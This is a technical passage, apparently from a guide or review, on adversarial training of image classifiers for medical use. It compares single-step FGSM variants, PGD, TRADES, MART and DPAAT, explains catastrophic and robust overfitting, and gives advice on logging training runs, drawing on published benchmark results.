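| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
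| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A random start raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%, but making the step too large brought it back to 0%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so it could not have been used to identify the failed models.

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training is 4.6 points ahead of single-step training with a random start, although they conclude that the two are equally effective. They base this conclusion on the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack. Much of the saving in their headline comparison of 6 minutes with 80 hours comes from a faster learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, which also speed up PGD training. With both in place, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and single-step training in 6.3,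 so using a single step made training about 2.8 times as fast.

Better evidence that the robustness is real comes from small networks for handwritten digits, where an exact solver can prove whether any perturbation in the ball succeeds. At a radius of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the single-step model and 96.7% for the PGD model.

Details of the random start matter. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues used a random start that moved each pixel value up or down by exactly half the radius, and then took a half-size step. When Wong and colleagues repeated this with ten seeds on handwritten digits, robust accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation under one point.

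### Catastrophic overfitting on one pixel

The zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting. The models were fairly robust to iterative attacks for part of their training, then lost that robustness within an epoch or two while still resisting the single-step attack.

An image with one black pixel shows how this can happen. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and let $\varepsilon=1$, so the attacker may brighten the pixel by any amount $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Suppose the loss is

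$$L(\delta)=4\delta(1-\delta)$$

At $\delta=0$ the slope is 4, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 at $\delta=1$. The single-step attack takes the full step to $\delta=1$, where the true loss is 0. An attack with steps of 0.25 moves to 0.25, where the loss is 0.75, and then to 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss reaches its maximum of 1.

A developer who trains on the single-step perturbation measures a loss of 0, so the weight update corrects nothing. The peak at 0.5 remains, and an attacker who takes smaller steps can exploit it. Training has met its objective by making the loss nonlinear between the original image and the one point that the attack reaches.

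Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the same pattern in a full-size network. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, starting the single-step attack from a zero perturbation. They tracked gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation limit. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in that region. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the single-step attack had been nearly as effective as PGD, with the average PGD loss never exceeding the single-step loss by more than 5%.

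The usual random starting weights give high alignment, about 0.85 in their network, which is why single-step training works at first.

### Why a random start helps, and where it stops helping

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the one-pixel example it is exactly $4\delta^2$, and a step of 0.7 instead of 1 would find a loss of 0.84 instead of 0. After a random start and clipping, many entries end inside the limit, which shortens the whole perturbation. For an image of $d$ pixel values, they prove that its root-mean-square L2 length is

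$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a random start gives a perturbation of length about $7.1\sqrt d/255$, compared with $8\sqrt d/255$ from a zero start. At a step of 16/255, where training with a random start collapsed, every entry ends at the limit and the length is again $8\sqrt d/255$.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, a shorter step from zero should work as well as a random start. Training with a fixed step of 7/255 from zero gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step from zero. All three figures are for models stopped early.

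When the step stays at 1.25 times the radius, the perturbation's length grows in proportion to the radius, so the benefit of the random start should disappear at large enough radii. This happened on CIFAR-10. Training that started from a zero perturbation worked up to a radius of 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

These thresholds suggest that perturbation length is only part of the explanation. A random start at a radius of 9/255 gives a length of about $8.0\sqrt d/255$, the same as a zero start at 8/255, but training collapsed only with the zero start.

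The thresholds also change with the data. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, random-start training already had 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, zero-start training reached 20.6% robust accuracy while random-start training collapsed to 0.1%, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat those runs with other seeds. A setting that works on everyday photographs may therefore fail on retinal images or tissue slides at the same radius.

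### Rival explanations

Wong and colleagues had attributed the benefit of the random start to the variety of perturbations it produces. When FGSM starts from a zero perturbation, it changes each pixel value by the full radius or not at all, so the network may become robust only to those changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD and pushing every entry of the final perturbation to the full radius. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Perturbations inside the ball are evidently unnecessary when the search takes several steps.

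In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) return to part of the variety argument under the name epsilon overfitting. They attacked a collapsed model with single steps of different lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, as expected if the loss peaks close to the original image. They blame perturbations of fixed size and direction, and recommend varying the step. Their experiments only partly support this. On tissue images, removing the random variation in step size from their method lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the rule that adapts the step to the curvature of the loss lowered it to 17.23%.

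Other accounts look at what the network learns. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a few "abnormal" training examples, whose loss the attack lowers instead of raising, appear before the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever a planted pattern appears. Here the perturbation would be the pattern, which could explain why single-step accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. The attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label and may leave a trace of that label in the image.

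*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network retains almost none of the features that several classes share. This loss may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. The finding is also hard to apply to a medical classifier with two diagnoses, because a feature common to both cannot distinguish them.

The evidence is strongest for curvature because researchers have intervened on it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with four filters and found that one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They also prevented collapse in large networks by penalising low alignment during training, but they could not trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

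Curvature alone does not explain why training fails to undo the damage. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights during the collapse, along with their running average, which stayed robust. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The training loss therefore does little to push gradient descent back toward the robust weights. This fits the one-pixel example, in which the loss at the trained point stays at zero however high the peak beside it is.

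### Remedies and what they cost

Early stopping is the remedy that takes the least compute. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. This kept robust accuracy at 38.86% for the zero start, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended before the model had finished learning. A loss of fourteen points of clean accuracy is usually too large for a diagnostic classifier.

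Early stopping also makes published results for the same method differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report a robust accuracy of 37.28% for zero-start training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while Wong and colleagues report 0.00%. Pan and Yao tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks run together, so a weaker test cannot explain their higher figure. They keep the saved model with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so if a run later collapses, they still evaluate a model from before the collapse.

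Another remedy is to penalise curvature directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds to the loss a term proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept 28.88% robust accuracy, compared with 0.00% for both the zero start and the random start, and 33.24% for ten-step PGD training. But the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain single-step training.

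A second attack step is often a better use of that time. It raises the number of backward passes from two to three, and at 8/255 it gave 48.43% against GradAlign's 47.58%. On SVHN the gap was five points. But at 16/255 two-step training became unreliable, averaging 9.92% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 14 points.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, adds almost no computation. It draws the random start from a range wider than the norm ball and omits the clipping. If that range extended to twice the radius and the step equaled the radius, the typical perturbation would be about 1.5 times as long as one from a zero start. The method's success on CIFAR-10 is another reason to doubt that perturbation length is the whole explanation.

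Pan and Yao trained these methods and more than a dozen others with one network, one schedule and three seeds each. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 |
| Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| AAER, which penalises "abnormal" examples | 77.67% | 47.38% ± 0.18 | 31 |
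| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| LIET, which removes label information | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT, which penalises differences in output | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

They conclude that good single-step methods match or beat PGD training in much less time, but this depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. Averaging the weights over the course of training adds six points to PGD, and the benchmark also applies averaging to the single-step methods. The best single-step methods in the table are about half a point behind PGD with averaging but take less than half the time, which is still a good trade-off.

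Rankings on one dataset do not reliably hold on another. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes, NuAT fell to 14.41% while PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90%.

Pan has since reported 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in about 63 minutes. His method penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, and resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four with it, though he notes that seeing no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain zero-start training, because the running average drifts along with the weights. Pan is also the lead author of the benchmark and of LIET, so an independent replication would be welcome.

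### SORA and the tissue images

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, matters more for medicine because they tested it on medical images. It estimates how far the single step should go. Suppose a step of length $s$ changes the slope of the loss from $g$ to $g'$. If the loss is quadratic, the step that maximises it is

$$s^*=\frac{s}{1-g'/g}$$

In the one-pixel example, a step of 1 changes the slope from 4 to −4. The formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is where the true maximum lies. For a full image, SORA computes the two slopes along the direction of the signed step. It gets the slope at the end of the step by extending the backward pass that updates the weights by one layer, to the image, which adds almost no computation. The estimate is available too late for the current batch, so SORA applies a running average of it to the next one. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate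 step between zero and the estimated length, which it caps at twice the radius. In practice, the numerator is a constant, 0.02.

They tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a public set of small tissue images, and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet:

| Method | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
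| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM and AAER both do well on CIFAR-10 but failed almost completely on the tissue images, so a medical developer can't rely on CIFAR-10 results alone when choosing a single-step method. SORA took the longest allowed step nearly throughout training on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST it kept shortening and lengthening the step, which suggests that the loss is harder to keep close to linear there.

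The 34-point advantage may overstate how much better SORA is for a single hospital task. The other methods used the best settings from earlier work, which were chosen mostly on everyday photographs. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but report that they either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found some that then did badly elsewhere. A hospital training only a tissue classifier could accept settings that do badly on photographs.

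A training radius of 8/255 also means different things for different methods. SORA's published algorithm clips the altered image to the valid pixel range but not to the norm ball, so a random start of 8/255 followed by a step of 16/255 can produce a perturbation of 24/255. N-FGSM also trains on perturbations outside the ball. The test is the same for all these models, but a paper that reports only "trained at 8/255" leaves out a threefold difference in the largest training perturbation.

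SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST was about 45.6% under ten-step PGD and 35.5% under AutoAttack. This ten-point gap is large compared with the six-point gap for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10. A developer who adopts SORA should not rely on PGD alone for the final measure of robust accuracy.

### What to log during training

Accuracy under the single-step attack is misleading on its own because it rises as the model fails. The basic log should also include accuracy under PGD on the same held-out images. The two stay fairly close in a healthy run, though Pan saw gaps of 15 points in runs that never collapsed, so a moderate gap does not by itself indicate a collapse. In a collapse, PGD accuracy falls while single-step accuracy rises.

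Ten steps is a sensible minimum for the PGD check. In one of Pan's collapsing runs, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the model. This is gradient masking, in which perturbations that fool the model exist but a short gradient search misses them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also advise computing the attack in single precision even when training uses half precision, since rounding in the gradients can make a model look more robust than it is.

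Checking once per epoch is too infrequent to detect a collapse before it happens. With checkpoints every 25 batches, Pan found that the whole collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. A ten-step check on 256 images takes 20 backward passes at the usual batch size of 128, less than 3% of the 766 in a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10, so a developer can run several per epoch with little extra computation. The checks should draw their random numbers from a separate generator, because Pan found that adding them to a run changed which seeds collapsed.

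PertAlign provides an earlier signal with almost no extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues define it as the cosine between the image gradient before the attack step and the image gradient during the weight update. In their CIFAR-10 example, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before single-step and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. Gradient alignment fell at the same time, but measuring it requires computing an extra gradient. Pan tracked a related cosine, between the training attack and a PGD attack, which declined for 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Either cosine gives enough warning to save a checkpoint or shorten the attack step.

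Running the single-step attack at several radii is another test that takes little compute. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. If a model trained at 8/255 scores higher at 6/255 than at 2/255, the attack is overshooting a peak in the loss, and the higher score overstates the model's robust accuracy.

After a run, Pan classifies it as failed if PGD accuracy dropped by more than 30 points in one epoch and stayed below 10% for the next three, while single-step accuracy stayed above 30%. These fixed thresholds suit CIFAR-10 but can't flag a model whose PGD accuracy never reached 30%, which is common on harder tasks. A developer should set the thresholds relative to the best accuracy in the run.

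Papers should report the result for each seed separately, because an average can hide large differences between runs. The four runs of Pan's method without resets had an average AutoAttack accuracy of 29.1%, but two were near 50.7% and two near 7.5%.

One of those failed runs would have passed most of these checks. Its PGD accuracy on held-out images stayed at 59.2% and its cosine at 0.85, but fifty-step PGD cut its accuracy on the test images to 25.6%. The only visible anomaly was its clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with about 80% in runs that did not fail. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution. In medical data, having images of the same patient in both the training and validation sets could have a similar effect, so the developer should split the data by patient before relying on any of these logs.

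## Iterative training with projected gradient descent

Single-step training collapses when the gradient at the starting point no longer describes the loss further out in the norm ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so the loss only has to be nearly linear over one short step. The extra gradient computations make training several times slower. PGD training also introduces a different problem, robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines while training still appears to go well.

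### The procedure

For each batch, Mądry and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$ inside the norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at $x+\delta$, and move $\delta$ by a step $\alpha$. Under L-infinity the step follows the gradient's sign. Under L2 it follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$.
3. If $\delta$ has left the ball, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point of the ball.
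4. Repeat the second and third steps until the search has taken $K$ steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final altered image, and adjust the weights.

Under L-infinity, one step of the search is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\big)$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. Suppose the radius is 0.03 and a step has taken a two-pixel perturbation to (0.05, −0.01). The L-infinity projection cuts each entry to the limit separately, giving (0.03, −0.01). The L2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation. Its length is $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.01^2}\approx 0.051$, so multiplying both entries by 0.03/0.051 gives about (0.029, −0.006). The L2 projection keeps the direction of the perturbation, while the L-infinity projection changes it.

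The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. At the true maximum, no small move within the ball raises the loss, so to first order a change in the weights affects the loss only directly, not by changing the perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds in practice for real networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on the observation that the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

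### More steps without a guarantee

A longer search can still stop at a lower peak of the loss. For example, the loss on a one-pixel image might have a peak of height 1 at $\delta=0.2$, a dip at 0.5 and a peak of height 3 at 0.9. A search that takes small steps must start beyond the dip to reach the higher peak. If it starts at 0.4, it climbs to the lower peak and stays there, however many steps it takes.

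The 100,000 restarts per image described earlier suggest that this rarely matters much, because the peaks had similar heights. The peaks were also far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image, so the searches had not kept finding the same point. In most runs the loss levelled off after a few steps. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD does. Their histograms cover only five handwritten digits and five CIFAR-10 images, which is weak evidence for a claim about networks in general.

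Searches from different starting points can reach loss maxima of slightly different heights, and even a small difference can change the predicted diagnosis. An image counts as robust only if every search fails, so extra starts can lower robust accuracy even when the average loss barely changes. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its MNIST network, attacked at a radius of 0.3 from one start, kept 93.2% accuracy after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With 20 starts, accuracy fell to 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

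### Choosing the steps, starts and radius

The number and size of the steps must suit the radius. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. These steps can change a pixel value by up to 14/255, which is enough to go from the centre of its allowed range to the edge, but not the 16/255 from one edge to the other. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses ten steps of the same size, which are enough to cross the whole range.

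The attack can miss the maximum loss if its steps are too short to reach it in the iterations allowed or so long that they overshoot it. The one-pixel loss $4\delta(1-\delta)$ used earlier has a maximum of 1 at $\delta = 0.5$. Ten steps of 0.01 from zero end at 0.1, where the loss is 0.36. Steps of 0.4 go from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.8 and back to 0.4, missing the maximum. A developer who lowers the radius to 2/255 for a faint lesion should therefore lower the step too, because the published step of 2/255 can move a pixel value from the centre of its allowed range to the edge in one iteration.

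According to Mądry and colleagues, several restarts per batch are worthwhile in testing but not in training, because in training each image gets a new random start every time it comes up. Ten restarts would also require ten times as much computation for the search.

The training radius should be at least as large as the radius in the threat model. The digit network, trained at 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that radius. But a larger radius requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image, although the same networks learned successfully with ordinary training. In a screening set with 90% healthy patients, a network that always answered "healthy" would have 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy while missing every diseased patient. Developers should check sensitivity, the share of diseased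 images that the model detects, alongside robust accuracy.

Because adversarial training needs capacity, shrinking the network could make it fail, even though Ma and colleagues blame the fragility of medical classifiers partly on oversized networks. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks kept gaining robustness on CIFAR-10 despite overfitting.

Some developers start with a small radius and raise it over the first epochs, so that the network can learn to diagnose before it is trained on full-strength attacks. This might keep it from predicting the same class for every image. The CIFAR-10 and digit results above all come from training at a fixed radius, so they give no evidence for or against raising it gradually. A paper that uses such a schedule should report it along with the final radius, since two models "trained at 8/255" may have been trained at that radius for very different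 lengths of time.

### Cost at equal epochs and at equal compute

A search of $K$ steps needs $K+1$ backward passes per batch, so seven-step training should take about four times as long as single-step training. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Wong and colleagues, PGD training took nearly six times as long (68.8 minutes against about 12) because it also ran for more epochs, about 39 against 29 judging by the reported time per epoch. PGD's robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher, but the two runs were not matched in epochs or compute.

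Rice and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with each method, under the L2 norm with a radius of 128/255. PGD peaked at 71.6% robust accuracy and single-step training at 70.8%, but ten-step PGD needed eleven backward passes per batch, while single-step training needed two.

Single-step training could run for about 160 epochs in the 68.8 minutes of the PGD run, but the extra epochs would probably be wasted. When Rice and colleagues ran single-step training for 200 epochs with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, training with the usual step size of 10/255 ended in catastrophic overfitting. With a step size of 7/255, robust accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 40.2%. A run of 50 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule ended at 46.8%.

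The time saved by single-step training might be better used for a larger network or several runs with different seeds. Wong and colleagues did not test a larger single-step network against a smaller PGD one with the same total compute, and Pan and Yao used one network throughout their 2026 benchmark. In that benchmark, weight averaging added six points to PGD and lengthened a run of nearly two hours by only about one minute.

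### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers often let a network train for as long as they can afford, because accuracy on new images seldom suffers. Rice and colleagues showed that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule cut the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) to a tenth. It then declined for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They found the same pattern on other datasets and under both norms:

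| Images | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |

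Under L2 on ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 37.0% to 5.2%. The same paper variously gives the radius for that experiment as 76/255, 128/255 and 3, so it isn't safe to compare the figure with other L2 results.

A stronger attack on the training images immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, the training attack is already strong enough, but the network's resistance to it does not carry over to new images. No attack on the training images can reveal this, so the developer has to test on held-out images. Single-step training can suffer from both problems, as the fall from 46.3% to 40.2% shows.

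Clean accuracy does not reveal the loss of robustness either. In the CIFAR-10 run under L-infinity, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell by eight points. Developers of medical classifiers normally keep the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy, which may be one of the least robust.

The best remedy that Rice and colleagues found was early stopping based on robust accuracy. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. That checkpoint reached 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen using the test images themselves. Penalizing large weights, masking random patches of the image and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping when training ran to the end. The only improvement came from adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier,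 which raised robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

Robust overfitting may be worse on small medical datasets, though the evidence is indirect. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes earlier work in which a network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images but did much worse on test images. A small dataset is easier to memorize. With L2 perturbations, the same network lost 5.7 points to robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many training images per class. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes, which makes the task harder, so the difference may not come from the number of images.

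Small datasets also make the remedy less reliable. When robust accuracy is near 50%, its estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 held-out images and 5 points with 100. An eight-point decline is easy to see with 1,000 images but could be mistaken for noise with 100.

### TRADES and MART

Plain PGD training uses only the altered images and gives the developer no direct way to trade robustness against clean accuracy. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from the fact that a model fails on an attacked image for one of two reasons. Either it was already wrong about the original, or it was right but the original lay within reach of a decision boundary. TRADES has a term for each:

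$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the diagnoses, and CE is the cross-entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards the correct diagnosis on the clean image. The second rewards giving the attacked image the same probabilities as the clean one, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. The weight $\beta$, written $1/\lambda$ in the paper, sets the balance between the two terms.

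The attack in TRADES also differs from ordinary PGD because it maximizes the divergence rather than the cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search cannot start there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the image before starting the search.

They illustrate the conflict between the two aims with a line divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$, in which the correct answer alternates from strip to strip. A perfect classifier has 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures. Most real images are not packed this tightly, but the trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10 too, with an 18-layer network and a radius of 0.031:

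| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. A medical developer should plot this trade-off on their own data before adopting a published weight. The second term doesn't use diagnostic labels, so a hospital could also compute it on unlabelled images from its archive.

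With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Most of that lead seems to have come from early stopping. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint and got 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists other differences between the two methods, in the penalty on large weights, the random start and the settings for batch normalization, a layer that rescales the network's internal values. Each of these is separate from the loss function but can affect the results attributed to it.

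MART changes how much each image counts. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and singled out the 13% of training images that it got wrong. They then retrained it without perturbing those images, and robustness dropped sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. The strength of the attack on the misclassified images hardly mattered, since FGSM worked about as well as PGD there. Their loss therefore puts more weight on images that the network finds hard:

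$$L_{\mathrm{MART}}=\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{BCE}=-\log p_y(x+\delta)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x+\delta)\Big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct diagnosis and $\delta$ comes from an ordinary PGD attack. In the boosted cross-entropy, BCE, the first part is the usual loss and the second penalizes a high probability for the strongest wrong answer. The KL term again asks for agreement between the clean and attacked images, but the factor $1-p_y(x)$ makes it count most where the network is wrong about the clean image.

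Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.9 to 0.6 on one image and from 0.3 to 0.1 on another. With two diagnoses, the divergences are 0.226 and 0.154, so TRADES would give more weight to the first image. MART multiplies the divergences by 0.1 and 0.7. At $\lambda=6$, the value that *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) takes from the original work, the terms become 0.14 and 0.65, so the second image has more weight.

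When a medical classifier has only two diagnoses, the single wrong answer has probability $1-p_y$, so the second part of BCE equals the first and BCE is twice the cross-entropy. The second part then only halves the relative weight of the KL term. A developer who copies $\lambda=6$ from CIFAR-10 is in effect using $\lambda=3$.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, applied the idea to medicine with a misclassification-aware training method for classifiers of melanoma, diabetic retinopathy and 14 chest diseases. They report better robustness than with standard PGD training. Mislabelled images are a risk for any such method, because when the network classifies one correctly, the loss counts the prediction as an error and gives that image extra weight.

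### A separate radius for each image

MART uses the same radius for all images, while *MMA Training* sets each image's radius from its margin, the distance to the nearest decision boundary. In *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) adjust the radius according to how much an attack raises the loss. They argue that a fixed radius pushes fragile images across the decision boundary, which lowers clean accuracy, and makes attacks on stable images too weak.

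Their method, DPAAT, first attacks every image in the batch at the same radius $\varepsilon$ and records the rise in loss, $\Delta L_i$. It then compares each rise with the batch average, $\Delta L_{\mathrm{avg}}$. If the first attack reached the edge of the ball, their rule simplifies to

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\left(2-\frac{\Delta L_i}{\Delta L_{\mathrm{avg}}}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and an average loss increase of 1, an image whose loss rose by 0.4 gets a radius of 0.48, and one whose loss rose by 1.5 gets 0.15. The average radius over the batch stays at 0.3. If an image's loss rose by more than twice the average, the formula gives a negative radius, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to handle it.

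The network then trains on equal numbers of clean and newly altered images, with an extra loss term meant to make its outputs on the two agree. The printed formula for this term has the wrong sign. It equals $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the outputs are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common, so minimizing it would drive the outputs apart. A reimplementation based on the paper needs the opposite sign.

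Li and colleagues tested DPAAT on HAM10000, a public set of dermoscopic skin images, using 800 training and 299 test images for each type of lesion. All the adversarial methods used seven-step PGD with an L2 radius of 0.3 and a step size of 0.15. The table averages results over three larger networks and three lightweight ones. I-FGSM is an iterative sign attack under L-infinity, and both attacks take 20 steps.

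| Training | Larger: clean | Larger: PGD | Larger: I-FGSM | Light: clean | Light: PGD | Light: I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.81% | 12.00% | 0.04% | 70.77% | 12.56% | 0.76% |
| PGD | 70.41% | 63.14% | 53.95% | 67.83% | 61.35% | 49.18% |
| PGD, half clean images | 71.66% | 60.19% | 45.87% | 68.72% | 58.23% | 44.76% |
| AMAT, an earlier per-image radius | 71.45% | 61.58% | 48.55% | 68.01% | 60.42% | 47.88% |
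| DPAAT | 71.93% | 65.46% | 54.00% | 69.48% | 63.81% | 54.84% |

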